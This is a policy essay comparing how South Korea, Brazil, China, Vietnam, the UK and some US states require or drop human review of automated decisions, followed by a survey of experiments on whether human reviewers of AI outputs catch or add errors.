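By September 2026, companies had asked the ministry only about ten times to confirm whether a system was high-impact under the law, according to the newspaper 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). The ministry is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI and hopes to finish in January 2027, or by mid-2027 at the latest.

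Legislators and companies want different changes. Members of parliament introduced nine amending bills between 22 June and 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would add AI that strongly influences job placement, the allocation of work or personnel management to the high-impact category. In October the main business federation sent the ministry 19 requests (조, *한경협 "사내 업무용 AI 규제 명확히 해야"…19개 개선 건의*). It wants companies that convert a general tool to a high-impact use to take over the duty to manage the risks. It cites the EU's rule as a model. This would move responsibility closer to the organisation that makes the decisions.

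South Korea looks less likely to repeal its AI Basic Act than to amend it. In November the presidential council adopted a framework for AI legislation that centres on the Act and gives amending existing laws priority over passing new ones, according to 세계일보's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동*.

### How Brazil lost its human reviewer

Brazil's data protection law of August 2018 let people ask "a natural person" to review decisions based solely on automated processing, including credit scores. President Michel Temer removed the reference to a natural person by decree in December 2018. In 2019 Congress restored a weaker guarantee of human review that left the details to the data protection authority. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, arguing that human review would make many startups' business models unworkable and reduce the supply of credit. Congress failed to override the veto, and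 the law took effect without the guarantee.

A Brazilian rejected by a bank's software can demand a review, but the bank may use another program to do it. Because the review doesn't require a human, this right does not count as a human oversight mandate.

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 would restore human review of AI decisions. As introduced in the Senate in May 2023, it let people request human intervention or review of any AI decision that significantly affected them, unless this was demonstrably impossible. Where the effects would be hard to reverse or could endanger life, it also required humans to be meaningfully involved and make the final decision.

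Brazil's Senate passed a weaker text in December 2024. It gives people affected by high-risk systems a right to human review, "taking into account" the context, the risk and the state of the technology. A company could use any of those qualifications to argue for less review. The Senate's list of rights has no equivalent of the rule on final human decisions.

The lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, may change the bill again. Its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, said in May 2026 that he would take the classification of systems by risk out of the bill and leave it to regulators, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas*. The Senate's text lists recruitment and medical diagnosis as high-risk. Without that list, the right to human review would depend on what each regulator decided. Ribeiro does favour human responsibility in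 principle, and said in November that people cannot delegate their own responsibility to machines, as quoted in Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026).

The bill has missed several target dates. Ribeiro first planned to present his text by the end of 2025. The Chamber's president then announced a vote for 9 June 2026, but that day he postponed it until the two houses could agree, as Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. By July the vote had slipped to after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 5 November the committee was still waiting for Ribeiro's opinion and had no date for a vote, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil’s AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026).

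Any change by the Chamber will send the bill back to the Senate. Most of the law would start 730 days after publication, so Brazil would have to publish it by about 2 January 2028 for the review right to apply on 1 January 2030. That is achievable, but another year as slow as 2026 would leave almost no margin. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that a separate consumer bill with a right to human review of automated decisions passed a Chamber committee in June 2026, but that bill also has further stages to pass.

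### China's right to refuse

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law has applied since 1 November 2021. If an automated decision has a major influence on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse to accept a decision made solely by automated means. If a loan applicant refused to accept a rejection made by software, the lender would presumably have to involve an employee, although the article does not specify what that employee must do.

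Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits most significant decisions made solely by automated systems, whereas Chinese companies may make them until someone objects. But Article 24 of the Chinese law has no exceptions for contracts or consent, so a lender could not override an applicant's objection by showing that the applicant had consented. Serious breaches of that law can cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover.

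China has no general AI law like the EU's. It regulates AI through a combination of national plans, rules for particular applications, technical standards and existing laws, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Some sector rules are stricter than Article 24. Rules from 2022 on online medical care forbid AI from replacing doctors in treating patients and ban automatically generated prescriptions. In the same year, the Supreme People's Court told courts that AI could assist judges but not decide cases for them. Since 2020, banks that approve online loans automatically have had to provide for human checks, and they must define in advance what triggers a check.

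These rules on human decisions all predate 2025, and the newer measures mostly address other problems. Draft rules on companion chatbots from December 2025 would have required a person to take over a conversation if a user talked explicitly about suicide. The 2026 measures described in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* provide for ethics committees and expert reassessment of AI research and development, not the review of decisions about individuals.

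China's official advice goes further than its binding rules. SESEC (2025), a European project on Chinese standards, has circulated the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in English. The framework advises users in key areas to avoid relying completely on AI for decisions and to be able to switch quickly to human methods after an accident. It is voluntary, so it does not mandate human oversight.

### Vietnam's dates

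Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. It replaced the AI provisions of a digital technology industry law that legislators had passed six months earlier.

Vietnam's law sets out the general principle that AI must not replace human authority and responsibility, and that people must keep control and be able to intervene. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can supervise and intervene, and deployers must preserve that ability. Because these duties require only supervision, a bank can still refuse loans automatically if its staff can step in.

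Systems already operating before March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health care, education and finance. Both deadlines fall well before 2030 and, unlike the EU's exemption for older systems, apply whether or not a system's design changes. The number of systems covered will depend on which ones the government treats as high-risk.

### Whether these countries are copying the EU

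The evidence of copying is strongest for Brazil and South Korea. Brazil's 2023 bill listed the same five abilities for supervisors of high-risk systems as Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the same order. The magazine Exame's *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial (PL 2338)* (2026) also describes the bill's approach to risk as similar to the EU's.

In South Korea, according to Park, the ministry asked him and other experts for advice immediately after the European Commission proposed its AI act in 2021, and later modelled its own law on the EU proposal, with weaker duties. It took the term "high-impact" from a Canadian bill that never passed. The ministry says its guideline on oversight draws on the EU AI Act and an American risk framework, and it plans to revise its guideline on impact assessments once the EU publishes a template.

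Lee-Makiyama and colleagues disagree, calling the similarities "merely superficial". They cite the low fines, lack of banned uses and emphasis on promoting industry. But these are differences in strictness, and a country can copy a law's structure while weakening the duties it imposes. FPF's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) places human supervision beside the EU's requirements for high-risk systems, and the two lists have much in common.

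The evidence of EU influence is weaker for China and Vietnam. Article 24 of China's law shares the GDPR's idea of a solely automated decision, and the law's drafters said they had drawn on international experience, but this does not establish where the article came from. Vietnam's law resembles the EU's in its risk levels and its separate duties for providers and deployers. Park groups the two laws together because both apply one set of rules across many sectors, but this similarity does not show that Vietnam borrowed from the EU. A Vietnamese legal site, Pháp luật và Phát triển, has published a detailed account of South Korea's act, so the EU's law was not the only possible model.

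### Japan and India

Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that does not require human oversight and sets no penalties. It relies on government guidance, international norms and cooperation with companies. The government worried that Japan had fallen behind in developing and using AI, and preferred to deal with harms through existing laws and voluntary guidelines.

India's reasons are similar. Its November 2025 guidelines state that existing laws on data, consumers and crime can cover AI, and that a separate law "is not needed given the current assessment of risks". Neither country's data protection law has an equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR, so borrowers rejected by an automated system have no general right to have a person decide. But India's policy leaves AI applications to sector regulators, so a banking or insurance regulator could require human review without an AI law.

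## Rules that let the human be removed

Japan and India have never given people a general right to a human decision. The United Kingdom had such a right but removed most of it in February 2026. Some American states no longer require a human to do certain work in which mistakes can kill. They license driverless cars, and Utah lets software renew prescriptions.

### The UK's replacement for Article 22

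The UK kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, 2026).

Suppose an online lender's software refuses a loan, with no human involved, based on the applicant's income and repayment history. Under the old article, the lender could do this only if one of the three exceptions applied. Now it needs no exception, only an ordinary legal basis for using the data and a set of safeguards. It must give the applicant information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For most decisions, the UK has therefore replaced something close to a requirement that a human decide with a right to human review afterwards.

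The older restriction survives for special category data, the legal term for sensitive data such as medical records. A life insurer could let software refuse applicants because of their medical history if the decision rested entirely on data they had explicitly agreed to let it use. Adding a credit record without their explicit consent would break that condition. The insurer would then have to show both a substantial public interest recognised in law and that the decision was necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. If it met neither the consent condition nor this alternative, a person would have to play a meaningful part before the refusal took effect.

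Police forces have their own version, which covers only decisions with adverse effects. They can withhold the four safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, so the suspect loses the chance to object. A person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, even if nobody requests it. EFF's *Law enforcement use of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a letter to ministers from rights groups and academics, warned that the police provisions would dilute crucial protections.

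The rule for the intelligence services is looser. A decision counts as automated only if the process includes no "opportunity" for a human to accept, reject or influence it, so the rule would not apply if an analyst could step in but never did.

### Growth, and who bears the burden

The government's main reason was economic. Its summary, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, describes "a more permissive framework". In December 2024 the minister Baroness Jones told the House of Lords that the reforms would help organisations use automated decisions to support growth, productivity and public services, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* (2024). She added that including the word "meaningful" in the statute would stop organisations from passing off rubber-stamping as human involvement. The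 Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's impact assessment, *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024), estimates a net benefit of £10.6 billion over ten years, but that figure covers the whole Act, including a digital map of underground pipes.

The trade association techUK supported the change as risk-based, arguing that most automated decisions, such as personalising a service or speeding up a login, are low-risk. Those examples are weak because Article 22 covered only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The Act sorts significant decisions by the kind of data used rather than by risk, so software can refuse someone a mortgage under the looser rule if it uses no special category data.

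The Public Law Project, a legal charity, similarly objected in evidence to Parliament that automated decisions can do serious harm without using sensitive data, partly because postcodes and similar details can stand in for ethnicity or class. It cited the algorithm that lowered the A-level grades of disadvantaged English students in 2020, and SyRI, a Dutch system that used records such as water bills to look for welfare fraud. These examples support the charity's point about data, but they are weaker evidence that a human check on each case would have helped, since a reviewer told to apply the grading formula would have lowered the same grades.

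Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, argued that companies used to have to justify automation and that the change makes individuals enforce their rights instead, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*. The refused borrower, for example, has to learn that software made the decision, understand that she can object, and find the time to do it. The Act requires the lender to give her information, but the Public Law Project complained that the Act does not clearly require a personal notice when the decision is made or an explanation of how the software reached it.

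Article 22D also lets ministers specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful and which decisions count as significant. They can add to the four safeguards but cannot amend the article that contains them. The Public Law Project wanted a minimum standard that ministers could not alter, requiring a reviewer with competence, training, authority and an understanding of the data. Baroness Jones had proposed such a standard when her party was in opposition.

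The EU has some influence over how ministers use these powers, because British companies benefit from its decision that UK law protects personal data adequately. The EDPB (2025), the board of European data protection authorities, drew attention to the powers over automated decisions. The European Commission (2025) nevertheless renewed the decision after examining the new Act and finding the UK's safeguards "essentially equivalent" to the EU's.

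### The regulator's test of meaningful involvement

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, proposed a test in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft, the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
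- be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The person must do this for every decision. If the lender's staff checked one refusal in twenty, the other nineteen would still be solely automated. The check must also come before the decision takes effect, so a bank whose employees review a case only after a customer complains fails the test. Designing the software or typing in the data does not count as involvement. An HR manager who examines an employee's clocking-in records and then decides to issue a warning about lateness would pass.

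The draft also excludes systems that only apply a rule a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. This exclusion is sensible for payment cards, but it leaves some doubt about whether the draft covers crude formulas like the one behind Robodebt.

These criteria resemble the EU's guidelines on token involvement, but failing them has a different consequence. In the EU, a lender with a token reviewer breaks the law unless an exception applies. In the UK, the same lender must provide the four safeguards, and if it already does so, it may have no reason to employ the reviewer. Some companies may therefore respond to a strict test by dropping the pre-decision check and keeping a few staff to handle objections.

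The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, describes wide variation in how organisations oversee AI. In a government survey of organisations that use AI, 84% said they checked its outputs, 67% said they did so to a significant extent, and 2% reported no oversight. The survey covered all kinds of AI, and organisations may overstate their oversight. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment tools. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, many said their tools supported human decisions, but the ICO found often no meaningful human involvement.

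That finding also suggests that solely automated decisions may be more common than businesses report. Only 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported making automated decisions in 2024. An employer that wrongly believes its recruiters are making the decisions would not have reported any. In another survey, 91% of adults were concerned that computers would make important decisions about them without human input.

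The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026, but its guidance was still forthcoming on 13 November, according to its *AdTech 3.0* (2026). It plans to publish the guidance in winter 2026, according to its publication plan, *Technology*. Since May, the ICO has also had a duty to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account, unlike ordinary guidance, but it is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

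### How California licensed cars without drivers

California's 2014 testing rules required a trained driver behind the wheel of every self-driving car, ready to take over. In December 2015 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed also requiring a licensed driver in self-driving cars offered to the public. Google, which had built a prototype without a steering wheel, objected. The department later dropped the proposal, and since April 2018 companies have been able to get permits for cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

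To get a permit, a company must certify that it has tested the car in the conditions where it will operate, and the permit covers only those conditions. Another agency, the Public Utilities Commission, licenses passenger services. In August 2023 it let Google's sister company Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire chief had objected that the cars were obstructing emergency crews.

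Supporters of driverless cars argue that human error contributes to most crashes, so requiring a human driver could preserve the danger the technology is meant to remove. But when California first allowed driverless permits in 2018, it had no large record of driverless travel to judge by. It relied on companies' tests and certifications, and on its power to suspend permits. It suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet and the DMV accused the company of withholding video of the incident.

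California still requires a communication link between each driverless car and a remote operator, who can talk to passengers and check the car's location and status but need not be able to steer. When a Waymo car is unsure whether it can pass a truck blocking its lane, for example, it can ask a remote worker, but the software keeps control of the driving. Waymo told a US senator in early 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, far too few to watch each car continuously.

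Arizona and Texas opened their roads to driverless cars at about the same time as California, with fewer conditions. Germany's 2021 law is much closer to a supervision rule, since it requires a "technical supervisor" who can switch a vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, bases its safety principles on the standard that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

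### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo now has the kind of evidence that California lacked in 2018. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The company made this comparison itself, and the result depends partly on which human drivers it chose. But the difference is large, and serious crashes are hard to hide because American companies must report those involving automated vehicles to a federal regulator. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance, too few for a firm comparison.

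An average can also hide a type of mistake humans seldom make. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

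The state acted even though nobody had been hurt, so a low rate of injury crashes was not enough to satisfy it. But it let the cars keep driving on city streets, where Waymo gives most of its rides. Waymo had opened freeway trips to the public only a year earlier, and most of its 270 million miles were probably on slower roads. A regulator can thus accept measured performance in place of a human in the vehicle, and limit its permission to the conditions where the company has demonstrated that performance.

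Some opponents of driverless trucks want a person on board regardless of the trucks' safety record. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills requiring a trained human in heavy self-driving trucks. The Teamsters union, which represents truck drivers, supported the bills for the sake of both safety and jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, arguing that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles already had the authority to regulate the trucks.

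### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah's AI policy office can relax particular rules for a company during a supervised trial. In January 2026 the state announced such an agreement with Doctronic, whose software can renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. For example, a patient taking blood pressure tablets answers questions about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. The software then sends a renewal to the pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor.

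The trial covers about 190 common drugs and only patients who already have a prescription. It excludes injections, as well as painkillers and attention-deficit drugs that people might misuse. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the renewals take effect. After that, the software can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor. The company must carry malpractice insurance for the software's decisions.

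Utah wanted to improve access to treatment. The state says renewals make up about 80% of medication activity, and patients who wait for an appointment may miss doses. Doctronic also offered evidence from 500 urgent-care consultations. Its software's treatment plans agreed with clinicians' in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched theirs in only 81%.

Agreement on urgent care is indirect evidence about renewals, where the main danger is that a patient's condition has changed without the patient noticing. The doctors' early checks are more relevant, but 250 cases are too few to rule out uncommon errors. Even if the doctors found no mistakes, the true error rate in that class of drugs could be as high as about 1.2%.

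John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, warned that using AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and doctors. A doctor renewing a prescription might notice weight loss or confusion that the patient would not report to a chatbot. This objection is strongest for elderly patients on several drugs and weaker where a busy practice already approves renewals without seeing the patient. Doctors also have a professional and financial interest in keeping the work.

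The Healthy Technology Act, a bill that Republican congressman David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would go well beyond renewals by letting AI qualify as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs. The state concerned would have to authorise the AI, and the Food and Drug Administration would have to approve or clear it. The bill would not require a doctor to review the prescriptions, although a state could. A similar bill failed in the previous Congress, and this one will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

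### What lawmakers accepted instead of a human

In all three cases, lawmakers or regulators gave permission before they had much evidence of how the systems would perform without people. The UK government wanted growth and more efficient services, California's regulators accepted companies' tests and the promise of safer roads, and Utah wanted easier access to medicines. Each kept people for cases that go wrong or that the software cannot handle. In the UK, someone reconsiders a decision if the person affected asks. In California, remote staff guide driverless cars when the software needs help. In Utah, doctors check the system's early prescription renewals and take the difficult cases.

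Performance is easiest to measure for cars, because both the company and the regulator can count crashes. A patient harmed by a wrong renewal may look like any other patient whose illness got worse. Wrongful loan refusals are even harder to count, because the lender never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The UK has removed the prior human check in lending, where regulators would find it especially hard to tell whether the software was doing better than the people it replaced.

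## What experiments show about human reviewers

Mandates for human oversight rest partly on the assumption that a competent person who reviews a machine's output will notice its errors. In experiments, reviewers correct some of the machine's errors, accept others and add some of their own. Whether they help overall depends on how often the machine is wrong and on the conditions they work under.

### Research up to 2024

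In 2022 Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of these algorithms. He compared the policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. He also argued that such policies do harm because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid responsibility for the results by pointing to the human reviewer. Wilson and colleagues draw on this argument. Green wanted agencies to show that oversight works before relying on it.

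Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination did worse on decisions and better on creative tasks. It also did better when people outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI outperformed people.

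Vaccaro's team measured the loss against whichever did better alone, the human or the AI, so their result does not support the inference by Wilson and colleagues that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. In a hypothetical example, a doctor using an early system is right in 65% of cases. A later system is right in 90% of cases by itself, and the same doctor using it is right in 80%. The doctor's involvement lowers the later system's accuracy by ten percentage points, but patients are still better off than they were with the early system.

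Most of those experiments predate capable language models. In a 2024 trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

Later trials found clearer benefits from giving doctors AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial from that year in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But doctors and AI together still did not reliably beat the AI alone. The newer research is therefore better evidence for giving doctors AI than for requiring a doctor to review its diagnoses, at least if accuracy is the only aim.

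### Recruiters and bankers with a biased system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment that bears most directly on EU law, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers paid each professional according to how one of their chosen applicants had done.

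About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" system that considered both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

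The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Some professionals also overrode it in ways that suited their own preferences. Before the task, Germans had tended to prefer German applicants and Italians to prefer Italian ones.

The payment scheme may have affected the result. The generic hiring model predicted performance better than the fair one (91% accuracy against 85%), so following it could make financial sense. A real employer would also have to worry about discrimination claims, but many employees face a similar incentive. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance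 on when to override the system, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not provide. In the Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical researchers can measure reviewers' mistakes more precisely, because they usually know the right answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

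Training does not remove automation bias. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. The researchers inserted serious errors into the advice that some of them received. Those physicians scored significantly lower than the others, by 14 percentage points according to a newsletter by Patel, even though they were free to reject the advice.

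Citing sources can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first unaided and then after seeing an AI system's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The physicians also judged whether each citation supported the system's answer. In cases where they had been right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 when no citation seemed to support the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random. Still, the result raises a concern about laws that rely on giving reviewers more information, because information that helps reviewers accept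 good advice can also make them more likely to accept bad advice. *AI Consilium* cites an earlier experiment in which visual explanations did not remove the harm done by biased recommendations.

Other studies found much less harm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined how experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. The experts abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and corrected a wrong judgment after correct advice in only 29. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a software trial in which pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's advice in just 0.6% of observations. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist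 care transitions* found no sign in physicians' notes that the physicians had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments.

Much of the difference comes from how often the advice was wrong. Dratsch's team made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, while the lung software was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), so it had few chances to mislead anyone. The mammography figures therefore overstate the harm a good system would do in practice. But reviewers may still miss at least as large a share of the errors that do occur, since people who rarely see a mistake have less reason to stay alert for one.

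### Whether reviewers lose their skills

An overseer needs enough skill at a task to recognise when a machine does it badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures, which she called an irony of automation.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can become cancer. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Polish researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after clinics introduced an AI detection tool. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one such growth fell by about a fifth within months, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

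The Polish study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial from 2026, describes the evidence on whether such tools improve or erode skills over time as scarce. If the effect is real, it threatens supervision rules most, because a loan officer who has not assessed an application unaided for five years may have little idea when to override the software, even with full authority to do so.

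### When a reviewer makes results worse

A reviewer can correct a machine's errors but can also replace correct outputs with wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 30% of those errors, which fixes 15 and leaves 35. The reviewer also wrongly overrides 2% of the 950 correct outputs, which adds 19 errors. The total is then 54 errors, four more than without review.

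More generally, suppose the software makes *E* errors in *N* cases, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overrides a share *w* of the correct outputs. Then *E*(1 − *c*) + *w*(*N* − *E*) errors remain, so review reduces errors only if *cE* is larger than *w*(*N* − *E*). In the example, a reviewer who wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs has to catch more than 38% of the errors to reduce the total. The table shows the results for different invented rates.

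| Machine errors in 1,000 cases | Share of errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly overridden | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 2% | 54 |
| 50 | 60% | 2% | 39 |
| 50 | 30% | 1% | about 45 |
| 200 | 30% | 2% | 156 |
| 10 | 30% | 2% | about 27 |

The same reviewer who removes 44 errors from a poor system adds about 17 to a very good one. If a system makes only ten errors, even a reviewer who catches all ten would make the results worse by wrongly overriding 2% of its correct decisions. As systems improve, reviewers have to intervene more selectively.

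Chanda and colleagues report counts that allow a similar calculation for real doctors. The AI system was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors' final answers were right in 31 of those. But their final answers were wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions in which the system was right. They therefore made 128 errors, compared with 92 if they had accepted every answer. The doctors were using the system for help with exam-style questions, not auditing it, so the study did not test a legal duty. It shows, however, that people can benefit greatly from an AI system and still do worse than if they had always agreed with it.

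Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad. If the 1,000 cases are all refusals of medical care, the reviewer in the first example gets treatment for 15 patients who were entitled to it, but also approves 19 requests that the insurer could properly have refused. Many people would accept that trade-off, so a rule that covers only refusals can be worthwhile even if it increases total mistakes.

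### AI that outscores doctors

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents to diagnose patients. Given a patient's initial complaint, it asks questions and orders tests. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians, who could consult reference materials, got 36% right. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

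The gap overstates the system's advantage over a hospital. The physicians worked individually, and the comparison left out the specialists and teams who usually handle such cases, as UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out. All the exchanges were simulated in writing, and the study did not measure patient outcomes, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*. But other AI systems also performed well. OpenAI's GPT-5, given a short prompt, reached 79% on the hard cases without Microsoft's coordinating software. In a separate study using records from a Boston emergency department, an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

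Such gaps weaken the argument that accuracy requires a human decision. If the generalists in Microsoft's study had replaced the system's diagnosis with their own whenever the two differed, accuracy on the hard cases would have fallen from 83% to 36%. Checking an answer can be easier than finding it, so a doctor might still notice that the system had overlooked an allergy. But the doctor should intervene only rarely and for specific reasons.

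There is less evidence on live supervision of real patients' conversations with AI. Clinicians in Boston monitored 98 patients' conversations with Google's medical chatbot, ready to step in. They never had to stop a conversation for safety, noted one fabricated statement and clarified information in five cases, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. The absence of safety stops among 98 patients is encouraging, but the true rate could still be about 3%.

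Besides accuracy, another reason to require a person is accountability. When a clinician signs a refusal of care, the patient can complain to the clinician's licensing body, and a court can question the clinician about the reasons. Even accurate software has no licence that can be revoked. The company is liable either way, so a named decision-maker matters most where the company might otherwise blame its supplier or claim that nobody knows why the system refused.

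People also need a way to contest decisions. Even if the scoring tool is 99% accurate, the Denver applicant whose file contains a stranger's eviction record needs someone to check the court record and change the result. A capable AI system could perhaps compare the names and dates as well as a person. But some people object to the rule itself, as with Australia's averaging of incomes, and a system that applies an unlawful rule perfectly will reject every such objection. Answering these objections requires authority to depart from the rule, which the law generally gives to people.

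Some decisions have no agreed correct answer against which to score either the person or the machine. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 covers risks to fundamental rights as well as inaccuracy. In hiring, the developer and the employer may define fairness differently, and the paper raises the question of whether the employer's overseer would have to accept the developer's definition, which a higher accuracy score cannot settle.

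### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) use Sterz and colleagues' definition of an effective overseer. Under this definition, the person must have the power to act, have enough information to recognise a problem, control their own attention and conduct, and want to do the job properly.

The experiments suggest that laws have concentrated on the two easiest conditions, power and knowledge. Colorado's definition of meaningful review deals mainly with authority, training and evidence. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study had complete power to choose and knew that the generic system could discriminate, but many lacked a reason to act on that knowledge. A law can influence reviewers' aims indirectly, for example by protecting them from retaliation or banning pay that depends on refusals.

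Attention depends largely on workload. Faas and colleagues gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Those who focused on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the system was likely to misjudge found the work more satisfying. Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, less than a tenth of the time these experts had for each answer.

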